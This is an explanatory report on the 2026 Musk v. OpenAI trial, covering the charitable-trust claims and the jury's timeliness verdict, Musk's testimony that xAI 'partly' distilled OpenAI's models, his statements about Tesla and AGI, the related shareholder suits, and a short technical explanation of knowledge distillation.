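# Musk's testimony that xAI distilled OpenAI's models to build Grok

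## What was the lawsuit, and why did Musk's own AI company come up in it?

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he helped found as a nonprofit in 2015, because he believed its leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own profit. His own artificial intelligence company, xAI, came up because OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he was suing as a competitor. On 30 April 2026, Musk testified in federal court in Oakland, California, that it was "partly" true that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own.

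A model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text or other data to answer users' requests. OpenAI's best-known models are the GPT series behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, and xAI's models share the name of its chatbot, Grok. An API (application programming interface) is a paid interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a company's model and receive the answers, without a person typing into a chat window. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the answers or probabilities produced by another (the teacher), and the student is called a distilled model.

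### The parties

Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever and several others. He told the jury that they meant it as a "counterpoint" to DeepMind, Google's profit-driven AI laboratory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). In 2015 Altman texted him to ask for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he did not want to fund something that then went in the wrong direction. Some weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. Musk gave about $38 million in the end, and much of the later case was about whether those messages attached conditions to the money.

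Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts that by 2017 the founders had concluded that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to raise capital and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others refused, and in February 2018 he left the board, promising to keep paying OpenAI's rent. OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, at first with a cap on how much investors could earn, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. The nonprofit still exists and owns about a quarter of the business.

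Musk started xAI in 2023. In February 2026 it merged with SpaceX, his rocket company. Quartz (2026) put the combined company's value at $1.25 trillion, compared with more than $850 billion for OpenAI. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time of the trial, so how OpenAI fared mattered a good deal to Musk.

### The claims

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit, and filed again in federal court on 5 August. By November 2024 his complaint contained 26 claims. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) report in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* that three days before jury selection, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him drop his fraud claims to "streamline" the case, leaving two claims for trial.

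The main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust exists when someone gives money for a stated charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it for that purpose. Musk said his donations had created such a trust, and Altman and Brockman had breached it by moving OpenAI's staff and intellectual property into the for-profit company. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), his lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos.

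The other claim was unjust enrichment. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had kept gains that in fairness were not theirs. Brockman disclosed during the trial that his stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach of trust. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* covers Gonzalez Rogers's pretrial ruling on Microsoft. She rejected a claim that Microsoft had also unjustly enriched itself, but found enough evidence that it knew of wrongdoing to send the aiding and abetting claim to a jury.

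Musk sought up to $134 billion in damages (some outlets say $150 billion), a court order restoring OpenAI's status as a nonprofit research organisation, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts. He asked that the damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm, so he would have received none of the money himself. But such an order would have severely damaged one of xAI's main competitors.

OpenAI denied all of it, saying that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever and that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary at the time. Sarah Eddy, one of its lawyers, argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, which would mean there was no trust to enforce.

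### Why xAI mattered to the defence

Time (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said in his opening argument, "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor." He argued that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, left when he did not get it, and showed devotion to its charitable mission only after it had succeeded without him and he had a rival company to promote.

Savitt used Musk's own conduct against him. On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of for-profit investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and OpenAI turned them down. Savitt brought up the bid on 30 April, the last day of Musk's testimony. Piedmont Exedra, whose reporter followed the cross-examination, took him to be implying that Musk would have run those assets for profit, as Musk accused Altman of doing. Savitt also got Musk to agree that xAI is a for-profit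 business and that it has not open-sourced its most current models (released them for anyone to use and build on). Part of Musk's complaint against OpenAI was that it had stopped open-sourcing its own. When Savitt asked why, if nonprofit ownership mattered so much, he had never set up a nonprofit to pursue AGI, Musk replied, "I did. I created OpenAI."

Two days before the trial, Musk messaged Brockman to gauge interest in a settlement, and Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk allegedly replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America". The Star's *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows* (2026) reports the exchange, based on a court filing of 3 May.

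It is less clear how much this helps legally. If Altman and Brockman did break a charitable trust, Musk's reasons for suing don't change that. A bad motive mostly damages a witness's credibility, which mattered here because Musk's account of what the founders had promised him was central to his case.

OpenAI raised a defence of "unclean hands", which lets a judge refuse relief to a plaintiff who has himself behaved wrongly in the matter at issue. It pleaded that Musk had done so by trying to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. As Law360 describes it, the defence concerned hiring, not the use of OpenAI's models. Savitt's question about distillation fits the same picture of Musk as a rival who took what OpenAI had built, but there is no sign that OpenAI based a separate defence on his answer.

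OpenAI had also countersued, accusing Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign", and Gonzalez Rogers had earlier found those counterclaims legally sufficient to proceed, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*.

### The trial

The trial began on 27 April 2026 with the selection of nine jurors. The jury was advisory, so it would give its view on whether the defendants were liable, and Gonzalez Rogers would then decide for herself. She planned to hear arguments about remedies separately, without the jury. Musk testified first, from 28 to 30 April. Other witnesses included Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

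Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear about the dangers of AI, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to allow it. On the morning of 30 April, before the jury entered, they argued over the planned testimony of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Molo, who planned to call him, had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or human extinction. "It is a real risk," Molo said. She accepted that he believed this, but said it was ironic that his client was developing the same technology. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes her as saying that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". Later she also refused to let the lawyers respond to jurors' own questions about AI safety. xAI could therefore come up in the trial as a competing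 business, but neither side could argue about whether its technology, or OpenAI's, is safe.

Microsoft's questioning was short, but it bore most directly on the eventual outcome. Musk had added Microsoft to the suit in November 2024, and the law gave him three years to sue from the time he knew he had a claim. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, showed him a Twitter post he had written on 24 September 2020, two days after OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model. "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft," Musk had written. He testified that he meant it at the time, but that Altman later reassured him OpenAI was still on mission.

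OpenAI made the same kind of argument about the rest of the case. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for the first count, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first two match limits of three years for breach of trust and two years for unjust enrichment, counted back from the federal filing. The third matches a three-year limit for the claim against Microsoft. OpenAI said Musk was years too late, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the cap on investors' profits. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to rule on this before trial, because it was a dispute about facts and she wanted a jury to hear it.

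### What the jury decided

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May and reached a verdict in less than two hours. The judge, Gonzalez Rogers, had already begun hearing Musk's damages expert in the remedies phase when the clerk interrupted to tell her. The jurors unanimously found that Musk's claims came too late. She accepted the finding and immediately dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

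The jury answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, so no one has ruled on whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman broke it or enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Microsoft helped them. No one has ruled on the unclean hands defence either, so there is no finding on whether Musk did anything wrong in building xAI.

Both sides have overstated what the verdict decided. Savitt told reporters that it was "a substantive one" and that it showed Musk had been sitting on his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. The jurors found that Musk sued too late, but they were not asked why. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, but the jury did not decide whether they had stolen anything.

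### Where the appeal stands

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested his chances were not good, because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a factual finding supported by evidence, and she said there was "a substantial amount" supporting this one.

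Part of the original case is still open. The spring trial did not cover Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought the trial had made them no easier to prove, because so many witnesses had described intense competition in AI. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims, any counterclaims and everything else without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). By 10 July Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims, though Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, were unsure that those claims "have legs".

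As of early December 2026, the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the charity claims, and it is unclear whether Musk has filed his appeal. The unfinished antitrust claims may be part of the reason, because a losing party can normally appeal only after final judgment on the whole case, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on the part she has already decided. xAI filed a notice of appeal with the Ninth Circuit in July, but in a different case, in which it accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

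## What exactly did Musk say about distillation?

Musk said that AI companies generally distill each other's models. When William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked whether that meant xAI did too, he answered, "Partly." He also told Savitt that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI", though he may not have been referring to distillation. Savitt did not pursue the subject.

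### The exchange

The exchange took place on the morning of 30 April, during the roughly two hours of questioning that ended Musk's testimony. Savitt spent part of that time on Musk's own companies. Robertson (2026), posting live from the courtroom for The Verge, reported that Savitt brought up a post in which Musk had said AI and robots would enable "sustainable abundance for all". Musk agreed that he markets xAI with the same optimism, at least "aspirationally".

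Savitt first had Musk define distillation, then asked whether xAI had ever distilled technology from OpenAI. TechRound, citing The New York Times, gives Musk's reply as "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies." Because this was about the industry and not specifically xAI, Savitt asked whether it meant yes, and Musk said, "Partly."

Savitt separately asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in its development. Musk answered, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI," according to Reuters' *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot* (2026). Validation means using one model to test or grade another. A developer might have a GPT model mark Grok's answers to test questions, then use the marks only to measure Grok's performance or also to choose which answers to train Grok on. Musk didn't say which he had in mind.

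Musk was combative on the morning he gave his one-word answer. He complained that few of his answers would be complete if Savitt kept cutting him off, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers did admonish Savitt for not letting him finish one. She rejected Musk's complaint about leading questions, which lawyers may ask in cross-examination. But none of the reports describes Savitt interrupting him on distillation. Musk's own lawyers could also have asked him to clarify the answer afterwards, and there is no sign that they did.

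### How the reports differ

Musk's quoted words all come from reporters. *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, announced a public audio stream starting on 4 May, after Musk had left the stand, and prohibited recording it. None of the press accounts quotes an official transcript, so the best way to check the wording is to compare the accounts.

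Slashdot's *Musk Concludes Testimony At OpenAI Trial* reproduces part of CNBC's report, and Bernama's *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026) carries a report by the German news agency dpa. Reuters described the exchange twice, the second time in *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026).

| Account | Distilling OpenAI's models | Other use of OpenAI's technology |
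|---|---|---|
| New York Times, in TechRound | "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies"; then "partly" | Not quoted |
| CNBC, in Slashdot | "Partly" true that xAI used some of OpenAI's models to train its own | Musk suggested that xAI had used OpenAI's technology to help build the company |
| dpa, in Bernama | Something "generally all the AI companies do"; then "Partially" | Not mentioned |
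| Reuters, 30 April | xAI used OpenAI to train its own models | Musk added the remark about validation |
| Reuters, 1 May | Not reported as a separate question | Asked why he used OpenAI to train xAI if he thought its model a danger, Musk gave the remark about validation |

"Partly" and "partially" mean the same thing, and the difference may come from dpa translating the answer into German and back. The word "all" matters more, because it turns a remark about a common practice into a claim that nearly every AI company distills its rivals' models. The Times and dpa both put their versions in quotation marks, so at least one of them has the wording slightly wrong.

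Reuters left out "partly" in its first report, and its headline went further, saying that Musk had "Used ChatGPT to Train Grok". Musk named neither ChatGPT nor Grok in any of the answers that reporters quoted.

The accounts disagree most about the second question, and its wording affects what Musk's answer means. If Savitt asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology at all, the remark about validation is a limited yes, and Musk may have been choosing a milder activity than training. If Savitt asked why Musk had used OpenAI to train xAI despite thinking its model dangerous, as Reuters reported on 1 May, Musk let the premise about training stand and gave a reason for it. The same three Reuters reporters covered the courtroom for both stories, joined by a fourth for the second, but different people wrote them up, so the later wording may be a loose paraphrase. CNBC's version is closer to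 the first possibility.

### What nobody asked

None of the reports show Savitt asking which OpenAI models xAI used, or for which version of Grok. Musk's answer could refer to an early version that xAI has since replaced, or to the one it was selling during the trial. He also gave no quantities, so "partly" could mean a few thousand OpenAI answers or many millions.

Musk also did not say how xAI got the outputs. It could have paid for them through OpenAI's API, hired a contractor who did, or downloaded collections of ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online. This matters because OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs. The testimony does not establish whether xAI was the customer or whether OpenAI knew what xAI was doing.

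Musk may not have known the details himself. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports his admission that he did not know what "safety cards" are, although xAI issues them. He also testified that he had read "just the headline" of a 2017 term sheet for OpenAI's restructuring. A chief executive could easily know that his engineers had trained on a rival's outputs without knowing which outputs or how many. If so, more questions might not have produced much more detail.

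### What "partly" could mean

Musk may have been admitting that xAI trained at least one of its models partly on OpenAI's outputs. Or he may have meant, more narrowly, that xAI only used OpenAI's models to check its own, and said "partly" because he could see why someone might call that distillation.

The remark about validation is the main evidence for the narrow reading. Musk made it in the same cross-examination, when Savitt asked about xAI's use of OpenAI's technology, and he spoke of checking a model, not training one. He was also reluctant to say yes, and dpa's reporter thought he had first tried to dodge the question.

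Even so, the broad reading fits the words better. Savitt had Musk explain what distillation is, then asked whether xAI had done it to OpenAI. If xAI had only tested its models against OpenAI's, the obvious answer was no, followed by the remark about validation. Musk instead gave a hostile lawyer a qualified yes under oath, when a denial would have served him better, which is fairly good evidence that some training took place. The news organisations all understood him this way too, but that adds little because they were interpreting the same few words.

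Musk's testimony is much weaker evidence of how much distillation xAI did than of whether it did any. "Partly" might mean that xAI used distillation for only some of its own models, or that OpenAI's outputs made up some fraction of the training data for one of them. CNBC's phrase "some of OpenAI's models" suggests a third possibility, that xAI distilled only some of OpenAI's models. None of the quoted answers settles which is right. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) kept closest to the testimony by saying that xAI had done so "to some extent".

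### How Musk described xAI

Musk also told the court that xAI was a relatively small player with only a few hundred employees, according to TechRound, which cites Impact Newswire. dpa noted that smaller AI companies often use distillation to save time and money, so xAI's size would give it a motive to distill. Musk does not seem to have connected the company's size to distillation.

But Musk had a reason to make xAI sound small, because that would weaken OpenAI's argument that he was suing as a competitor. Headcount is also a poor measure of what xAI could spend, because by then it was part of SpaceX. OpenAI readily agreed that xAI had fewer users than it did, since a company that is behind has more to gain from damaging the leader.

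### What the two sides did with the answer

The coverage includes no public explanation from Savitt of why he stopped at "partly". He most likely already had what he needed to question Musk's motives. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes Savitt implying that Musk's safety concerns "seemed to sharpen whenever someone else had the wheel". The admission that xAI had trained on the models of a company Musk called dangerous helped Savitt make that point, and further questions would have given Musk a chance to explain it away.

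Not every outlet treated Musk's testimony about distillation as important. Piedmont Exedra's account of the day covers Savitt's other questions about xAI but omits distillation. Ars Technica's list of seven stumbles, published the same day, also omits it. Semafor called it perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far and expected it to come up again.

The reports by Reuters, dpa and Semafor include no comment from OpenAI or xAI on Musk's answer, and neither company appears to have clarified it since. Semafor's writer wondered whether Musk feels entitled to distill from ChatGPT because he helped start OpenAI and believes others stole it from him. That is a guess, and none of the reports describes him making that argument in court.

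Neither side appears to have returned to distillation before the jury retired. The closing arguments on 14 May were largely about whom the jurors should believe. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the defendants could not win if the jury distrusted Altman. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates". Musk's answer on distillation would not have helped her much in attacking his credibility, because in it he conceded something against his own interest.

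The Verge's *Musk v altman closing arguments analysis* (2026) says that, to the degree Grok works, it's apparently because Musk distilled other people's models. That goes well beyond Musk's "partly", which doesn't specify how much of Grok's ability came from OpenAI. The jury didn't need to consider distillation because it decided the case on whether Musk had sued in time.

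## Did Musk contradict himself about Tesla and AGI?

Musk did not quite contradict himself, but he made Tesla's AI work sound much less ambitious in court than he had online. On 29 April 2026, the day before Savitt asked him about distillation, he testified that Tesla had no concrete plans to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). Eight weeks earlier, he had posted that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI". AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it.

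Both statements can be true if Musk was describing Tesla's current work in court and predicting its future in the post, which is roughly how he explained them. His claim that Tesla was just trying to make cars drive safely is harder to defend, because Tesla was also building a humanoid robot.

### The testimony

Before cross-examination began that day, Musk told the jury that Tesla was "not directly competitive with OpenAI". According to AIChief's *Tesla is not pursuing AGI*, which reproduces The Verge's live coverage, he said Tesla worked on "real-world AI" for driving and was "literally just trying to make the car drive from A to B safely". xAI was pursuing AGI, and he called it "technically competitive" with OpenAI.

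Savitt began his cross-examination that day with these answers. Lopatto and Robertson (2026) report in The Verge that Savitt showed a post Musk had written on X on 4 March 2026. Musk wrote that Tesla "will be one of the companies to make AGI" and would probably be the first to make it "in humanoid/atom-shaping form", presumably a robot that can handle physical objects. Musk replied that Tesla would likely achieve this in the long term but was not making AGI right now. The Verge's *Musk insists he wasn’t kneecapping OpenAI* reports that his own lawyer, Molo, later came back to the subject, and Musk repeated that Tesla wasn't currently working on AGI.

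Electrek's *Musk's AI empire is unraveling* (2026) reports that Musk, under oath, answered "No" when asked whether Tesla had any concrete plans to pursue AGI. Electrek is a news site about electric vehicles and has been very critical of Musk. Futurism (2026) instead quotes him as saying that "Tesla is not pursuing AGI", with no qualification. He may well have said both, at different moments. The difference matters because a denial of concrete plans is easier to defend than a denial that Tesla is pursuing AGI at all.

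Electrek treats the testimony and the post as a plain contradiction, but its summary of the testimony, that Musk said Tesla won't build AGI, leaves out his answer about the long term. Electrek also describes him as "facing perjury charges" on the stand, but there is no sign that anyone has charged him. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, and the US Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads.

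### Why OpenAI asked

xAI could only partly support OpenAI's picture of Musk as a competitor. It did not exist until 2023, so it can't explain what he did while he was on OpenAI's board. Tesla might. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes Savitt asking a series of questions about Musk's competing loyalties to OpenAI and to his other companies.

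One of Savitt's examples was Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher whom Musk hired in 2017 to run Tesla's computer vision work. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me," Musk wrote at the time, "but it had to be done." Musk testified that Karpathy was already leaving. Brockman contradicted him the following week, saying Musk had come to him with "an apology and a confession".

Savitt also asked about Musk's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, made during the founders' arguments of 2017 and 2018. Musk had said in a deposition that he discussed merging the two. Savitt showed the jury an email in which Karpathy, by then at Tesla, argued that OpenAI was burning cash and that its funding structure would not let it compete with Google. Karpathy thought the best path might be "a for profit pivot" and a link to Tesla. Altman later testified that Musk had pushed for either a controlling stake or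 a Tesla merger, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

The most awkward document for Musk's account of Tesla was probably an email to Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve. Musk told Newell that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google DeepMind and had decided to attempt the same thing through Tesla. DeepMind was trying to build general AI, not just a self-driving system, so Musk seems to have had something like AGI in mind for Tesla at that point.

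A plan from that period doesn't show what Tesla was doing in 2026. But Musk's public reason for leaving OpenAI's board in 2018 was a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two companies don't directly compete, unless the conflict was only over hiring or Tesla's ambitions have shrunk since.

### What Tesla has told investors

Tesla's reports to investors since the trial describe a much broader AI business than the one Musk described to the jury. In its letter for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla said it aimed to "revolutionize transportation, energy and productivity" through its "leading real-world AI". Musk had used "real-world AI" in court to mean driving. Tesla also reported that it had shut down the Model S and Model X lines at its factory in Fremont, California, and had begun construction there for its humanoid robot, Optimus.

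*特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (StatementDog, 2026), a Chinese-language record of Tesla's second-quarter earnings call, reports that the company forecast more than $25 billion in capital spending for 2026, with further increases over the next two or three years. The money is for robotaxis, Optimus, AI computing, a chip factory and solar manufacturing. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Tencent News report, says that in the third quarter, research and development spending rose 69% from a year earlier to $2.76 billion while net profit fell 43%. Capital spending more than doubled to $4.73 billion, though analysts had expected about $7.5 billion.

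None of this money is labelled as AGI spending, and much of it has nothing to do with AGI. A robot that moves parts around a factory could be worth building even if it isn't generally intelligent. Tesla's heavy investment in AI and robots therefore doesn't show that Musk's "no" was false.

Neither Musk nor Tesla appears to have said anything more about AGI at Tesla since the trial, but Musk has kept making very large predictions about robots. On the 21 October earnings call, he said humanoid robots would become the world's biggest industry and might one day outnumber people, according to the Chinese business news item *马斯克：人形机器人将成为全球最大产业* (每经网, 2026). He expected Tesla to solve Optimus's remaining problems, including its AI, by the end of 2027, and said it could deliver the robot to other companies only after that. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*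 (Lambert, 2026) lists the hands and durability among the other obstacles.

### Do the explanations hold up?

Musk's explanation was about timing, and it mostly resolves the apparent contradiction. He can consistently say that a company will do something eventually but isn't doing it now. This accounts for everything The Verge reported him saying about AGI when Savitt showed him the post.

The sentence that Futurism quotes is harder to read as meaning only that Tesla doesn't have AGI yet. Pursuing something means working towards it before you have it. By Musk's account, xAI was pursuing AGI though it hadn't built it, so "not pursuing" has to mean more than "doesn't have it yet". And if Tesla will probably be the first company to put AGI in a robot, it's hard to see how it could do that without working towards AGI at some point. Musk could say that this work hasn't started, but Tesla's Optimus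 robot looks a lot like the start of it.

Musk's stronger defense is the word "concrete." Tesla can have a factory line and a delivery date for a robot but only a vague hope that the robot's software will one day match people at most things. If Electrek reported the question accurately, I would not call his answer false.

Only Electrek reports that word, though, so the defence is only as good as its account of the question.

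Musk might also have meant different things by AGI, which Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026) calls "hard-to-define". He could have been thinking of a capable robot in the post and of something more like ChatGPT in court. But he wrote that Tesla would be "one of the companies" to make AGI, so he meant the same AGI that the others are trying to make, and the robot was just the form Tesla's version would take. Taking AGI in the post to mean a capable humanoid robot would also hurt Musk, because Tesla was plainly pursuing one on the day he testified.

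None of these explanations justifies the remark that Tesla was "literally just" trying to make a car drive safely. Musk hadn't forgotten about the robots, because when Savitt mentioned an "AI-enabled robot army" later that day, Musk jumped in to say that he had used the phrase "robot army", but not in a military sense. The best defence is that the subject was competition with OpenAI, and a factory robot doesn't compete with a chatbot. That's reasonable, but the jury still got a very incomplete description of Tesla's AI work.

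### Tesla's dealings with xAI

The statements could also be consistent if Tesla builds the robot and xAI supplies the general intelligence. In September 2024 Musk said Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI", but by January 2026 xAI was telling investors that it wanted to develop AI to power robots like Optimus. On 11 March, a week after the AGI post, Musk confirmed a joint project called Digital Optimus, which Electrek describes as an integration of Grok into Tesla's products. Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi now has Grok too.

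xAI bought $430 million of Tesla's Megapack batteries in 2025. On 16 January 2026, Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's preferred stock, on what Tesla called market terms consistent with those of other investors, according to Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026). xAI merged with SpaceX a few weeks later in an all-stock deal, so Tesla's stake presumably became SpaceX shares.

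This division of labour fits the business facts fairly well, but it doesn't fit Musk's post that Tesla would "make" AGI. None of the reports mentions him offering this explanation in court. It would also be risky for him to say this to Tesla's shareholders, some of whom were already suing him for moving AI work out of Tesla.

### The shareholder suits

Tesla shareholders filed three suits in the Delaware Court of Chancery on 24 May, 10 June and 13 June 2024, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in Tesla's financial filings. The suits are derivative, so the shareholders sue on Tesla's behalf and any damages go to the company. The law firm Fenwick's summary, *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Tesla's Texas Forum Bylaw*, lists claims of insider trading, misappropriated assets, poor board oversight, and the taking of corporate opportunities related to xAI. TechYes reports the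 allegation that Musk and the board knowingly diverted talent and resources to xAI. Electrek adds that the resources allegedly included thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips, which companies use to train AI models.

Whether Tesla pursues AGI matters most to the claim about corporate opportunities. Delaware law generally forbids an executive to take a business opportunity for himself if the company could afford it, it falls within the company's line of business, and the company has an interest in it. If Tesla is a car company with some driving software, then AGI was arguably never its opportunity, and Musk took nothing from it by founding xAI. If Tesla is going to be one of the companies that make AGI, the shareholders have a much better argument. The testimony therefore supports Musk's defense against the shareholders, and the post weakens it.

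Both statements date from 2026, but a court would care mainly about Tesla's business in 2023, when Musk founded xAI. The Newell email may be more useful to the shareholders than either statement, since in it Musk described Tesla as his means of competing with DeepMind. The allegation about chips and staff doesn't depend on AGI, because if Musk did send Tesla's chips to a company he controlled, Tesla lost them whatever it had planned to use them for.

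At a hearing in October 2025, the shareholders' lawyer argued that Tesla had also lost much of Musk's time to X and xAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction*, the defence replied that the claims "nitpick" Musk's behaviour when investors should be grateful for their returns.

No court has decided who is right. On 13 April 2026, about two weeks before Musk testified, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed all three suits because they belonged in Texas. Tesla had moved its legal home there in June 2024, and its shareholders had approved a bylaw requiring derivative suits to go to Texas courts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026) quotes David saying she would "not second-guess" their choice.

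The move could still end the suits. Texas now lets companies limit derivative suits to investors who own at least 3% of the shares, and at Tesla only Musk owns that much, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). Tesla has conceded that Delaware law governs the claims wherever a court hears them. Texas would still apply the 3% rule if it counts as procedure, but nobody seems to know whether it does. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026) reports that the shareholders asked Delaware's Supreme Court on 13 May to revive the suits. The court does not appear to have ruled.

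### Could the post have misled investors?

A suit over the post itself would be a different kind of case, in which investors sue for their own losses. The main federal rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. An investor has to show that the statement was about something a reasonable investor would think important, and that the executive knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

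The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives predictions extra protection. A company and its executives are generally not liable for a forward-looking statement if it comes with meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The quoted words of Musk's post contain no warning, so he would probably need the second protection. He told the jury that Tesla would likely make AGI in the long term, which helps him because it suggests that he believed what he had posted.

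An investor would do better to argue that the post implied Tesla was already working on AGI, and that Musk's testimony shows it wasn't. A statement can mislead by leaving out a fact like that. But courts often dismiss vague optimism as something no reasonable investor relies on, and Musk gave no date, product or budget for AGI. The investor would also have to show that Tesla's shares fell because the truth came out. The three Delaware suits can't be based on the post, because shareholders filed them almost two years before Musk wrote it.

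## How is one language model trained on another's answers?

A developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, keeps the good answers, and trains the student to make those answers more probable. An outside customer can do this because it requires only the teacher's text. The original form of distillation also used the teacher's output probabilities, which the owner of a closed model usually keeps private. A rival's model can also grade the student's answers, and whether that counts as training depends on how the developer uses the grades.

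### The original method

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to compress a large model, or the combined predictions of several, into one small enough to serve many users without heavy computation. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already done something similar.

Their models classified images and sounds, but a language model makes the same kind of choice every time it picks the next token (a word or piece of a word). It gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

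$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities.

Suppose the teacher has to continue "She poured the coffee into a" and has only three candidates: "cup" with a score of 4, "mug" with 2 and "bowl" with 0. At $T = 1$ the exponentials of the scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Setting $T = 2$ halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

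A training text that gives only "cup" treats "mug" and "bowl" as equally wrong, while the teacher's probabilities show that "mug" is a much better second choice. The higher temperature gives the unlikely words more weight in training, though it adds no information, since both sets of probabilities come from the same three scores. At $T = 1$, the student's probability for "bowl" could be off by a large factor and barely change the loss.

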